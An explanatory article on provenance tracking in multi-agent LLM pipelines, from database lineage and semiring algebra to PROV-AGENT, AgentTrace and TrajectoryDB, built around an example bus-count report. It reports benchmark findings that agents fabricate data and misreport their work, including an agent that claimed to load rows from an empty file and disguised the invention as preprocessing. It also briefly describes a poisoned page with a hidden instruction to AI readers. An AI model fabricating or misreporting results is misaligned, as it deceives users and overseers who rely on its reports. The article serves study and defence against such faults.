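# Provenance tracking in multi-agent AI pipelines: tracing, quarantining and rolling back fabricated data

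## What provenance means in databases, workflows and agent pipelines

Provenance, also called lineage, is a record of the inputs and steps that produced an output. Database researchers began to formalize it around 2000, at first for data warehouses and for scientific databases assembled from other databases. Designers of scientific workflow software developed their own versions. Since 2025, researchers have been adapting these methods to pipelines of large language models (LLMs). In all of these settings, the practical aim is to find everything that came from a bad input, withdraw what is no longer valid and keep the rest.

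The problem of lost provenance predates LLMs. Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001) pointed out in a May talk, *Data Provenance*, that the record of where data came from typically disappears when people copy, transcribe or transform a database. A pipeline of AI agents does those things at nearly every step. An agent is an LLM that works on a task with instructions, tools and often some memory. The runtime is the ordinary software that runs the model's calls, tools and memory.

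Four agents might work together to write a report on a city's buses. A searcher collects documents, an extractor writes out the figures in them, an analyst computes totals from those figures, and a writer turns the analyst's notes into prose. Each agent reads the previous agent's output and often nothing earlier. The finished report might contain the claim, meaning a single statement that can be true or false, that the city has 65 electric buses. The writer cannot tell from the analyst's notes whether the 65 appeared in a document or was made up.

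### Three kinds of fault

Fabricated data is data that an agent in the pipeline made up and passed on as if it had found or measured it. For example, the extractor might fail to open the southern depot's inventory and write "25 buses" anyway. No document contains that number, and no outsider interfered.

Poisoned input is false or manipulative content that an outsider placed where an agent would read it. For example, someone might edit a wiki page to say that the southern depot has 250 buses, or hide a sentence on the page telling AI readers to leave that depot out. If the extractor copies the 250, it has worked correctly, because the figure is in the source.

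A stale record was once valid, but someone has since corrected or revoked it. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a facility that changes operator. A system can look up the new operator correctly and still send a notice to the old one, because a plan it saved earlier names the old one.

The remedy depends on the fault. If a page was poisoned, everything else taken from it is suspect, whereas a stale inventory only has to be replaced with the current one and the results recomputed. Auditing the source documents won't reveal a fabricated figure, because the fault began inside the pipeline. In each case, someone must also find out what else the bad item reached, a problem database researchers have worked on for a quarter of a century.

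### Where, why and how

A database stores tables of rows, and a query is a short program that computes a new table from the stored ones. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguished two kinds of provenance for query results, and the field still uses this distinction. Where-provenance is the location in the source from which the query extracted a piece of data. Why-provenance is the source data that had some influence on the result being there.

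The survey *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) illustrates where-provenance and why-provenance with a travel site. One table lists agencies and their phone numbers, and another lists tours. A query returns the name and phone number of every agency that offers boat tours, including HarborCruz. The where-provenance of the name "HarborCruz" in the result is one cell in the agency table. Its why-provenance also includes the row for a boat tour to Monterey, because HarborCruz would not be in the result without that tour.

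Cheney and colleagues use the term "witness" for a set of source rows that is sufficient to produce a result. HarborCruz has one witness, consisting of the agency's row and the tour's row. A second agency, BayTours, runs two boat tours and so has two witnesses, each consisting of the agency's row and one of the tour rows. A flat list of the three contributing rows would not show that BayTours would remain in the result if either tour alone were deleted.

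Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, added how-provenance, which also records how the source rows combined. Their motivation was trust. In their example, two result rows have the same contributors, *r* and *s*, but the query can produce the first from *r* alone and the second from *s* alone. Someone who stops trusting *r* should drop the first row and keep the second, but a flat list of contributors doesn't show this.

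All of these notions describe a computation as well as its data. Cheney and colleagues show pairs of queries that always return the same rows but give those rows different provenance, so working out provenance requires knowing what the program did.

### A polynomial for one claim

Return to the 65 buses, and suppose for now that ordinary database code computes the total. Source A is the northern depot's inventory, which lists 40 electric buses. Source B is the southern depot's, which lists 25. Source C is a press release from the transport authority which states that the city has 65. Green and colleagues write the joint use of sources as a product and alternatives as a sum, so the claim has the provenance

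A·B + C.

Setting each withdrawn source to 0 and every other source to 1 shows whether the claim still has support. If the press release turns out to be unreliable, C becomes 0 and the expression equals 1·1 + 0 = 1, so the claim stands. If the northern inventory is then withdrawn too, A also becomes 0 and the expression equals 0·1 + 0 = 0, so the claim has no support left.

The same expression can be evaluated with other values to get different information. In ordinary arithmetic, setting all three sources to 1 gives 2, the number of separate derivations. The values can also be levels of trust, with the product meaning "the lower of the two" and the sum "the higher of the two". If A is high, B is low and C is medium, the two inventories together get low trust and the press release gets medium, so the claim gets medium.

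All of these are instances of a commutative semiring, which is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that follow the usual rules (order does not matter, multiplication distributes over addition, anything times 0 is 0) but without subtraction. Green and colleagues proved that a system gets the same result whether it attaches the values to the sources before running the query or runs the query on bare symbols and fills in the values afterwards. The system can therefore compute the polynomial once and store it. If a source is later no longer trusted, the system can update the answer with a little arithmetic instead of running the query again. In a talk the same year, Green and colleagues named trust conditions and the propagation of deletions as intended uses, for a system in which many parties share data.

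The polynomials can hold more detail than the bus example needs. Green and colleagues read 2*s*² + *rs* as three derivations, two that use *s* twice and one that uses *r* and *s* together.

The notation has limits. In the example, A·B treats "65" as a claim that needs both inventories, but a database's built-in SUM would still return 40 without the southern inventory, where the polynomial predicts no total at all. *ProvSQL* (Sen, Maniu and Senellart, 2025), which added provenance tracking to the PostgreSQL database, had to extend the algebra to cover such aggregates, and it reports that totals computed from other totals still have no clear general treatment. Claims that rest on an absence, such as "no other depot has electric buses", are harder still. According to *Data Flow Control* (2026), researchers have no universally accepted formula for queries that subtract one table from another.

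Another weakness is that a polynomial includes only the dependences that someone recorded. The formula counts C as a separate source. But if the press office got its 65 by adding up the same two inventories, C is not independent support, meaning evidence that does not depend on the bad input. The correct expression would then be A·B + A·B, which is 0 whenever A is 0.

### Delete and Rederive

Databases often store query results so that they don't have to recompute them for every reader. When the source data changes, the database has to update those results. *Maintaining Views Incrementally* (Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian, 1993) gives two algorithms for doing this without recomputing everything from scratch.

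The simpler algorithm keeps a count of derivations for each stored row. The row with the total of 65 starts with a count of 2. Withdrawing A lowers the count to 1, withdrawing C lowers it to 0, and the algorithm then deletes the row. It needs little storage because it keeps only the count, not the derivations themselves.

The other algorithm, Delete and Rederive (DRed), keeps no counts. It deliberately deletes too much, then restores whatever still has support. Suppose the city has 13 bus routes, the analyst computes an average of five electric buses per route, and the writer puts that average into a sentence. Then the northern inventory, A, turns out to be bad.

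1. **Delete.** The algorithm removes A. One derivation of the total uses A, so the total goes. The average depends on the total, so it goes too, and the writer's sentence goes with it. B, C and the number of routes stay, because nothing connects them to A.
2. **Rederive.** The algorithm checks whether the surviving data still yields any of the deleted items. The press release still states 65, so the total comes back. With the total in place the average comes back, and after it the sentence.
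3. **Insert.** If a corrected inventory is available, the algorithm adds it and computes what follows from it.

If C had also been bad, the total would have had no support in the second step, and all three items would have stayed deleted. The third step can leave the database with two conflicting totals. For example, if the corrected inventory lists 38 buses, the two depots add up to 63, but the total from the press release is still 65, and the algorithm does not choose between them.

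The excess deletion wastes work. *Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations Revisited* (Motik, Nenov and colleagues, 2019) works through an example in which removing one fact also deletes four derived facts, two of which are immediately restored. The waste grows when inference chains are long and when facts have several derivations.

In return, DRed protects against circular support, which can easily arise when agents read one another's work. Suppose the analyst's notes cite the writer's draft for the figure of 65, and the draft cites the notes. If every outside source is removed, each still has a derivation from the other, so under simple counting neither count reaches zero. DRed deletes both before it looks for remaining support, and then finds none.

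### The W3C PROV vocabulary

Scientific workflow systems track provenance in coarser units. They run a series of programs over files and log each run. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published a common vocabulary for such logs, called PROV. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) explains PROV's three basic terms. An entity is a digital artifact or a piece of input data. An activity is a process that consumes entities and generates new ones. An agent is the operator or system responsible for an activity.

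In the bus pipeline, the northern inventory is an entity. The extraction is an activity that used the inventory and generated another entity, a table of figures. The extractor is the agent. In PROV, "agent" covers people and organizations as well as AI agents.

PROV's links point backwards in time, from a result to the activity that generated it and from that activity to whatever it used. Reversing these links gives a provenance graph, whose nodes are data items and steps and whose arrows run from each source to what came from it. An item's descendants are everything that can be reached from it by following the arrows. If a laboratory finds that an instrument's calibration file was wrong, it can search the file's descendants for every result that needs another look. It can also trace the arrows backwards from any one result to find the inputs behind it. PROV-AGENT, an extension of PROV, applies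 the same scheme to the prompts and replies of AI agents.

A plain graph records less information than a polynomial. It shows that A, B and C are ancestors of the total, but not that the total can be derived from A and B together or from C alone. The graph is enough for the first step of DRed, which needs only the descendants. For the second step, a workflow system has to rerun the affected programs. It relies on the seldom-stated assumption that each program is fixed code with known input files, and that the same code on the same files should give the same result.

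### What changes when a step is a language model

Cheney and colleagues divide methods for obtaining provenance into eager and lazy. An eager system carries notes on the data's origin through the computation, while a lazy system waits until somebody asks and then reasons backwards from the source, the output and the program. Language models make both difficult, because nobody can inspect a model to see which inputs it combined or how. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, treat the model's computation as unknown and experiment instead. Their system, BLIP, in effect looks for a witness by trial, searching for a small part of the input text that leads the same model to an equivalent answer. Trying every subset of *n* sentences would take 2ⁿ runs, so BLIP ranks passages by relevance and discards the rest in blocks.

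For the bus total, such a search could return the two inventories or the press release, and BLIP can keep searching for further witnesses. Lin and colleagues describe a weakness in the method. The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, and a model given only the number 3 will also answer 3. The search would then return that one number as the provenance of the average, even though it reproduces the answer without explaining it.

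The algebra of Green and colleagues covers queries in which adding rows never removes a result, so if A and B suffice, then A, B and a thousand irrelevant rows suffice too. The language models that Lin and colleagues tested did not always have this property. Lin and colleagues took passages that were enough for an answer, embedded them in larger selections from the same document and asked again. Across three older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2 Flash), the answer stayed equivalent in 88 to 94 percent of cases on average. Newer models may do better, but the algebra requires the property to hold in every case.

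Influence is just as hard to determine from the outside. Any text in a model's context during a call may have affected what it wrote. *Cordon* (2026), a system that applies database-style transactions to agents' actions, therefore draws an arrow wherever a result "was computed from, summarized from, decoded from, or otherwise influenced by" an earlier one. Searching for matching strings would miss some of these links, because a summary can reveal a secret without repeating any of its words.

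However, the runtime can record only what went into a call, not which inputs affected the output. Suppose the analyst is now a model, and its context held both inventories, the press release and a page D about the color of the buses. The cautious record is A·B·C·D, which treats every input as necessary, so if someone withdraws page D, the total must be withdrawn too. The record no longer has the plus sign that marked alternative derivations, so the second step of DRed can't restore the total without another run.

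When a model is asked which sources it used, its citations are themselves generated text and can be unfaithful, as *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) points out. Lin and colleagues tested this by asking the same three models to list the sentences behind an answer, then giving each list to GPT-4o as its only context. GPT-4o reached the same answer from 65 percent of the lists by GPT-4o mini, 74 percent of those by GPT-4o and 53 percent of those by Gemini 2 Flash.

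Rederivation assumes that the same rule applied to the same facts gives the same conclusion. Lin and colleagues gave each model 500 question-text pairs, 50 times each, with the model set to always pick the most likely next word. The wording deviated in roughly 1 to 7 percent of runs and the meaning in at most 3 percent. These rates are low, but a question about a text already in the context is a favorable case. An agent that chooses its own searches has many more points at which a second run can diverge.

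*Confining Nondeterminism* (2026) proposes keeping a project in a deterministic, versioned chain of steps, which a model's output can enter only as a fixed file with its own version. The model may write a program, for instance, but a deterministic step runs it. The model remains as opaque as before, but provenance downstream of the stored file works as it does in a database.

Lastly, a model can produce a claim that has no source. A harmless version of this occurs in databases when a query writes a constant of its own into the result. Cheney and colleagues give such a row an "empty" lineage to distinguish it from a row that is not in the result at all. In a polynomial, a constant has the value 1, the product of no sources, so setting sources to 0 can never remove it. Likewise, the extractor's invented figure of 25 buses would remain even if every document in the archive were withdrawn. Removing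 it requires giving it a variable of its own, which means treating the extractor's output as a source.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* identifies a made-up tool-call parameter by its lack of a valid path back to the context. LMLineage, a system by Hou and colleagues, estimates how much of each output sentence comes from the input. It matches the sentence to input passages, each of which contributes its own confidence multiplied by its similarity to the sentence. If the contributions total less than 1, LMLineage attributes the remainder to the model's own knowledge.

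A missing path is a reason to check a claim, but the claim may still be true, because what a model learned in training is often right. False claims can also have complete paths, as those from the poisoned wiki page and the outdated inventory do. Recording influence cautiously, by drawing an arrow from every item in the context to every output, makes this test less useful because it gives even the invented 25 a path back to documents that never mention it.

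## How agents come to pass on fabricated data

The extractor that invented "25 buses" could not open a file but still had to hand something on. Yang, Liu and Xu (2026), in *SciIntegrity-Bench*, put seven models in much the same position. Each model ran as a single agent that could execute code, read and write files and draft a report. Three tasks asked for an analysis that the data could not fully support:

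- A file of sensor readings from industrial machines had nine column headings and no rows.
- A record of electricity demand had gaps, though it included one week of real readings.
- A file of ocean measurements lacked many of its temperature, salinity and pressure values.

Every model attempted each task three times under each of two prompts, for 63 runs per prompt. One prompt forbade the agent to stop, ask questions or report failure before it had finished the report. The other left out those orders but did not include explicit permission to report failure.

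| | With the ban on stopping | Without the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with made-up data | 36 of 63 (57.1%) | 35 of 63 (55.6%) |
| Runs that did not disclose it | 13 of 63 (20.6%) | 2 of 63 (3.2%) |

Without the ban, agents made up data almost as often but nearly always admitted it. Made-up data with a clear label does not count as fabricated, since nobody is passing it off as measured. But the label has to stay with the numbers. Yang and colleagues found that agents frequently put the admission in a limitations section and left the findings, tables and recommendations unchanged. If the next agent receives only a table, the numbers will look like ordinary measurements.

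The 57.1 percent figure depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Under the ban, no model made up data on the electricity task, and GPT-5.2 never did on any task, although according to the paper's abstract all seven models did. The other six models made up data in every run of the sensor and ocean tasks, which accounts for all 36 cases (6 models × 2 tasks × 3 runs).

Ten of the 13 undisclosed cases involved the empty sensor file. With that file, Claude 4.6 Sonnet reported loading 2,400 rows, gave a bearing temperature of 62.3°C and drew up a maintenance schedule for four machines that do not appear in the file. The script that generated the numbers was named and laid out like an ordinary preprocessing step. A provenance graph of such a run could show an unbroken path from the report through the script to the sensor file. To catch the problem, someone would have to notice that the file has no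 rows.

Nobody could honestly complete these tasks as set, so the results show what agents do once data is missing, not how often data goes missing in ordinary work. Yang and colleagues labeled the runs themselves and didn't measure whether two people would agree on the labels. Most of the seven models already have successors.

Developers can also tell agents explicitly that they are allowed to fail. The prompts in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Zhou, 2026) state that declaring a failure carries no penalty. In a test with weaker models in the main roles, the pipeline recovered 12 of 14 quantities from a published study and reported the other two as not measured. This result can't be attributed to the prompts alone, because the pipeline also rejects numbers that lack an approved source.

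### Real numbers attached to the wrong result

When agents have data and can run their own experiments, invention is harder to tell apart from careless reporting. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine recent agents 15 open research problems each. Each problem was a scientist's proposed follow-up to one of their own papers, and the agent had to run the computational experiments and write the new paper. Failing one criterion was enough to fail the integrity check, and 114 of the 135 papers failed, most often because they described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. The 21 papers that passed came from three agents. GPT-6 Astra, which also did the grading, wrote 11 of them.

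In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined the released judgments and files to find out what had gone wrong. Papers failed the criteria that compare them with their code 52 percent of the time, the criteria that trace their numbers 38 percent of the time, and the criteria for results typed directly into the code only 1 percent of the time. In a typical case, a paper claimed 400 passes over the training data and the logs showed 320. The verdicts also depend on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, it passed 12 where GPT-6 Astra had passed 6, though both judges found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents.

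Alfaqeeh and colleagues then took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and checked each by hand against the agent's files. They counted only numbers with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, so a claim such as "65 buses" would not have qualified.

| Label | Numbers | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | 158 | A file gives this value for the quantity that the paper describes |
| Wrong source | 47 | The value appears in the files only as something else |
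| Not found | 6 | No file supports the value |
| Not a claim | 45 | The number is a setting or an extraction error |

The sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automatic checker had approved, so the raw counts do not give the overall error rate. After reweighting, an estimated 69 to 77 percent of results were traceable, depending on the part of the sample. About four in five of the unsupported numbers had the wrong source. One paper, for example, gave its proposed method a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline. In other papers, the agent reported a standard deviation as a mean, or the result of a single run as an average over several.

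Misplaced and invented numbers need different repairs. If the extractor copies the northern depot's 40 buses into the southern depot's row, the correct figure is still in the southern inventory, so repeating the extraction fixes the table. If the extractor invented a number because it could not open the inventory, repeating the extraction would not help. A misplaced number is also linked to the wrong source in the provenance graph. The 40 came from the northern inventory, so correcting the southern one would not change it.

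However, the label "wrong source" does not prove that an agent copied the number from that source. Result files contain so many values that a number can match one by chance. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this with deliberately altered numbers, 88 percent matched something in the files. At that rate, if agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, about 47 would have matched anyway, which is how many did. Invented numbers might match less often, since the altered ones were close to real results. Still, the count alone can't show whether agents misplaced real numbers or invented them, so each match has to be judged individually. A match with a four-digit baseline score from the same experiment is hard to explain by chance. But when another paper reported an overhead factor of 1.57, the only match was a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds, which could easily be a coincidence.

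For the same reason, searching the files for a reported number is a poor test, which accepted 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around each matching value in the files. It then repeats the comparison with ten slightly altered numbers, such as 0.4573 and 0.4593 for a reported 0.4583. The checker certifies the original number only if enough words overlap and the number scores higher than all ten altered ones.

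The human labels matched the checker's verdict on 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But the checker certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of the rest were traceable. A language model given the same evidence recognized nearly all the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7.

Across 99 of the papers, the checker certified on average 76 percent of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra and 63 percent of those from GPT-5.6 Sol. For each of the other seven agents, the average was between 8 and 17 percent. These seven included Claude Opus 5.5, although the official judge had rated its integrity almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's. A likely reason for the discrepancy is that the judge applied only two or three number-tracing criteria per paper, so it may have checked mainly headline results.

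These were long, unsupervised projects in the computational and physical sciences, and results may differ in shorter or better supervised work. Kosmos, an AI system for scientific research, links every statement in its reports to an analysis notebook or a paper, but according to Zhou, independent scientists judged only 81 of 102 such statements (79.4 percent) to be accurate. Some of the other 21 may be faulty interpretations of correct numbers, so the error rate is not a rate of fabrication.

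### What later agents do with an error

When one agent in a pipeline makes an error, other agents that read its work may correct the error, repeat it or build on it. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 chains of agents, half with two agents and half with three. Each chain worked on one of ten general topics, such as photosynthesis, vaccines or the Roman Empire. The first agent answered a prompt, and each later agent received that prompt and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new version.

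Jamshidi and colleagues split every answer into individual claims, compared the claims with reference facts and also had a language model judge them. They combined the results into a hallucination score from 0 to 1, where lower is better, and measured factual accuracy separately.

| Chain | Hallucination score, first to last agent | Factual accuracy, first to last agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.413 to 0.345 | 0.795 to 0.790 |
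| Three agents | 0.422 to 0.272 | 0.789 to 0.769 |

Hallucination and accuracy can fall together, which Jamshidi and colleagues explain by following claims from one agent to the next. The later agent corrected a false claim in 35 percent of cases, weakened one in 19 percent, kept the error in 21 percent and made it worse in 7 percent. It deleted the claim in another 11 percent, and in about 4 percent it distorted or removed something true. Deleting doubtful claims lowers the hallucination score but can also remove correct details.

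The order of the models complicates this explanation. GPT-5.3's average score equals the average for first agents to six decimal places, and the average for LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, an older open model, equals that for third agents. Evidently GPT-5.3 always went first in these chains and LLaMA always went third, so some of the change may come from switching models. A separate comparison varied the order. When GPT-5.3 went last, the final hallucination score was 0.326 or 0.338, compared with 0.417 for GPT-5.3 working alone, and accuracy was 0.789 or 0.791, compared with 0.792. Passing an answer along therefore seems to reduce hallucination, but most of the loss in accuracy disappears when GPT-5.3 is compared with itself.

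Jamshidi and colleagues also list chains with planted errors and chains of five and seven agents in their setup, but they give no separate results for them. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tracked a planted error in each of six software frameworks for connecting agents. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions, then counted the agents whose output relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, the notice eventually reached every agent, even where some agents were assigned to review the work.

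In two frameworks where a central agent coordinates several workers, an error that began with the coordinator reached all the agents. An error that began with a worker reached about 10 percent of them in one framework and 16 percent in the other.

Xie and colleagues also fitted a simple contagion model to their measurements. If each affected agent passes the error to a reader with probability β, an agent that reads *k* affected agents picks it up with probability 1 − (1 − β)ᵏ. Where all agents read one another, the fitted β was 0.37, so an agent that reads three affected agents has a probability of 1 − 0.63³, or about 0.75, of picking up the error. In a simple chain, β was 0.92. The fitted chance that an affected agent would drop the error was at most 2.5 percent per round.

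Those rates apply to a notice that arrived with the authority of an instruction. When Xie and colleagues inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message instead, it reached the final result in about 12 percent of runs or fewer in nearly every combination of framework and task, though in one combination it did so in 47 percent. Neither test quite covers an extractor's table, which the analyst receives as another agent's finished work.

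An attacker can exploit these differences by choosing how a poisoned input is worded and where it enters. A fabricated figure is unplanned and appears wherever an agent lacks data, usually in the format the next agent expects.

The chains that Jamshidi and colleagues built corrected many errors, whereas the notice in the experiments by Xie and colleagues almost always persisted. A plausible reason is that a model can use its training to correct another agent's mistake about photosynthesis, but that training doesn't cover which data source a project uses or how many electric buses are in the southern depot. Unless the analyst agent opens the inventory, it has little basis for questioning the figure of 25.

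## The case for recording the whole run as a graph

The extractor's failed attempt to open the southern inventory went through the runtime. If the runtime had saved it, anyone who later doubted the figure of 25 buses could have found the failure. One approach to containing bad data therefore extends workflow provenance to agents by recording every prompt, response and tool call in one provenance graph, along with the ordinary computing steps around them.

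### PROV-AGENT

Many agent frameworks already log prompts and responses, but *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji et al., 2025) points out that these logs are usually separate from the records of the rest of the workflow. The logs can show what an agent answered without showing which later simulation or file depended on it.

PROV-AGENT keeps the three basic terms of W3C PROV and adds more specific types under each.

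| PROV term | Types in PROV-AGENT | Example from the bus pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | AI agent | The extractor |
| Activity | Tool execution, model invocation, ordinary task | The attempt to open the southern inventory |
| Entity | Prompt, response, domain data, data on hardware use | The table of figures |

A model invocation uses a prompt and a particular model and generates a response. Each tool execution is linked to every model invocation that informed it. Ordinary tasks have the same kinds of links, so a single path can run from a sensor reading through a model's answer to the next simulation.

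Much of the data comes through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data sources. An MCP tool has defined inputs and a return value. Once a developer adds one line above the tool's code, the recording software, Flowcept, saves both at every call. A wrapper around the model saves each prompt and response, along with the model's name, provider and settings.

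Flowcept also uses data observability, which means watching message queues, databases and file systems without changing the application. A companion paper, *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025), describes how each program holds its records in memory and sends them in batches to limit the slowdown. A central service then translates them into a common format based on PROV. A sample record from a chemistry workflow lists the inputs to one bond-energy calculation, the resulting energy, the start and end times and the computer that ran it.

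### Tracing a bad printing decision

Souza and colleagues tried PROV-AGENT on a workflow that Oak Ridge National Laboratory is developing for a metal 3D printer. Sensors at the printer collect data on each layer, a supercomputer simulates and scores the options for the next layer, and an agent uses GPT-4o, running in the cloud, to choose among them. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished, so the example queries used a distributed workflow that mimics the planned one.

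Suppose the agent makes a bad decision for layer 2. An investigator can trace it as follows:

1. The decision leads back to the tool execution that produced it.
2. The tool execution leads to the model invocation, with the exact prompt and response.
3. It also leads to its other inputs, which are the scores, the simulation's result and the agent's decision for layer 1.
4. The scores and the simulation's result lead back to the sensor data for that layer and the original setup of the experiment.

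Comparing neighboring records can then locate the fault. If the sensor reading is implausible, the trouble began before any model was involved. If the stored scores are right but the prompt contains different ones, the code that assembled the prompt is at fault. If the prompt is correct but the response contains a poor choice, the model made the mistake.

A forward search of the same graph finds the decision's descendants. Each decision is an input to the next, so the descendants of one bad decision include every later decision in the print, which can have thousands of layers. The search identifies everything the error might have affected, but not which layers would have turned out differently without it.

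Souza and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary. It demonstrates five kinds of query but doesn't measure how complete the records are or how often a query leads to the true cause. The review *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) credits PROV-AGENT with connecting agents' decisions to the wider workflow. It argues that records should also cover decisions by other kinds of AI model and include the model's confidence and the rule that turned its output into an action.

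Developers have to add recording code before a run, and a call that bypasses it leaves a gap in the graph. *AgentTrails* (2026) instead reconstructs provenance from raw logs afterwards and joins several runs into one graph. This requires no advance preparation, but the software has to infer dependencies that the logs leave implicit.

### How AgentTrace ranks likely causes

A long run can have too many ancestors to check by hand. Wang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, presents a way to rank them. The system builds a graph from the run's logs with three kinds of edge:

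- **Sequence** edges connect consecutive actions by the same agent.
- **Message** edges connect one agent's sending of a message to another agent's receipt of it.
- **Data dependency** edges connect an action that produces a value to an action that uses it. The system finds them by tracking references to variables.

Starting from the step where an error appeared, AgentTrace follows the edges backwards for up to ten steps. It then gives every action it has found a score:

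score = 0.70 × position + 0.20 × structure + 0.05 × content + 0.03 × flow + 0.02 × confidence

Position is where the action comes in the run, and structure is how it connects to other actions. Content covers signs such as the words "error" and "maybe". Flow covers changes of agent and the importance of the agent's role, and confidence covers how sure the agent sounded. The ranking takes about 0.12 seconds and doesn't require a language model.

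Wang tested the system on 550 synthetic runs of 8 to 15 actions, each with one planted bug.

| Method | True cause ranked first |
|---|---|
| AgentTrace | 94.9% |
| AgentTrace with position only | 87.3% |
| GPT-4, given the whole run | 68.5% |
| Random choice | 9.1% |

In one test run, an agent extracting findings from research papers wrote that one technique was being replaced, although the papers described improvements to it. The final report called the field's main type of model obsolete. AgentTrace correctly identified the extraction step as the source of the error, while GPT-4 picked the next step, where another agent repeated the mistake.

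The high score depends heavily on position, and 60 percent of the bugs were planted in the second or third step. Wang argues that early mistakes also do the most damage in real systems, but a test with chosen bug locations can't establish that. Accuracy was still 92.7 percent for bugs in the seventh step or later.

The published formula also makes the 87.3 percent hard to explain. Two of its four position features are an action's place counted from the start and its place counted from the end. After scaling, these always add up to 1, so they cannot affect the ranking. The other two are the action's depth in the graph and its distance from the error, which cancel out in the same way if the run is a simple chain.

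The comparison used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the gap is weak evidence about current models. The test also assumes accurate logs and a single cause. Of the 28 runs where AgentTrace missed the cause, 12 had several plausible ones. The search must start from a visible error, but a report with the wrong number of buses may look normal.

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) relies less on position. For each suspicious step, its method tests whether an earlier fault explains the problem. If none does, the step produced a bad output from valid inputs, so the fault began there. The method also discards errors that the agents later corrected. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) links each node of its graph to the original log entries, so the raw text remains available during the search for a cause.

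### A database for agent runs

PROV-AGENT can store its records in existing databases, but Zheng and Yang (2027) argue that agents' runs need a database of their own. Their paper, *TrajectoryDB*, proposes a design for one, which nobody has built yet. They call the full history of a run a trajectory. It consists of sessions, turns, steps and messages, each containing the next, and it branches whenever an agent starts a subagent.

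The proposed database would support searches that depend on the order of events. For example, a search could distinguish an agent that edits a file, fails a test and edits the file again from one that edits the file twice and then fails the test. When subagents work at the same time, their events have no single correct order, and the database would have to represent that too.

A graph of the whole run would also make it possible to reconstruct what a model had in its context at a given moment. Agents on long tasks often replace earlier messages with a summary to save space. If an agent then breaks a rule, the reason may be that the summary omitted it, and checking this requires the original messages. Zheng and Yang examined a month of data from a service they operate and found that 80 percent of sessions changed earlier context, through summaries, shortened tool results or other edits. A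 database that saved only the newest message each time would therefore often fail to reproduce what the model received.

TrajectoryDB would also track the provenance of judgments. Suppose a language model checks the claim of 65 buses and marks it as supported. The database would store the text it checked, the evidence, the judging model's name and the criterion. If someone later corrects the southern inventory or replaces the judge, a query could find every judgment that needs repeating.

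Deciding when a run is over is harder. Some sessions last for weeks, with hours or days between requests, so the database can't safely close a graph after a period of inactivity.

### Influence is not support

The main objection to relying on such a graph comes from *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works that distinguishes what influenced a result from what supports it. An item influences a step if the step would have gone differently without it. An item supports a claim if its content, taken as true, gives enough reason to accept the claim.

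Suppose the extractor's memory holds a false note that the southern depot bought ten electric buses last week. The note leads the extractor to reopen the inventory, and this time the file loads and lists 25. Although the note caused this step, the inventory is the only evidence for the figure of 25. Withdrawing every descendant of the note would therefore remove a correct figure. But someone who checked only the evidence for that figure would miss the note, which might lead to a harmful action next time.

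For cases like this, Wang and colleagues tell annotators to record that the memory triggered the action, whether or not the memory was true. Annotators should record that the memory supported the action only if an outside reader would judge that its content justifies the action. When the error is discovered, they add a link showing that new evidence contradicts the memory and another marking the claims that relied on it as invalid. The memory stays in the graph, so an auditor can still trace its effects.

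A claim can derive from a source that doesn't support it, as when the inventory lists 25 buses on order and the writer reports them as in service.

Wang and colleagues therefore describe two views of a run. The process view is the whole graph, including every step and everything it used, produced or triggered. The support view keeps only the links that show support, contradiction, invalidation or the derivation of content. It also adds a "support candidate" where content could have passed from an item through a step into a claim but nobody has judged whether it supports the claim.

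In the worked example, the support view keeps 7 of the graph's 20 links, drops 13 and adds 4 candidate links. One candidate link connects a discredited memory to the final answer. An auditor can see from it that the memory may have reached the answer, but not whether the answer relied on it. The support view cannot replace the process view, because very different runs can produce the same support view.

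More detailed logging of what each step used or produced would not show whether an item influenced the output or supports a claim. Testing influence usually means removing the item and running the step again, or tracking how its content spreads. Testing support means comparing the item with the claim. For agents that must be auditable, Wang and colleagues recommend logging each step and spending the rest of the budget on replay and careful annotation, instead of logging every word a model produces.

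The objection limits what a process graph can prove. A complete graph is still useful for deciding where to look, because an item that never reached a step, directly or through earlier steps, cannot have influenced that step.

### Records by the runtime and records by the model

The links in a provenance graph also differ in who or what produced them, and Wang and colleagues distinguish three such origins.

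| Origin of the record | Example from the bus pipeline | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| The runtime wrote it during the run | The call to open the southern inventory returned an error | The call took place and failed |
| A person or model inferred it afterwards | A reviewer judges that the inventory supports the figure | The reviewer reached that judgment |
| The agent declared it | The extractor's table gives the inventory as its source | The extractor made that statement |

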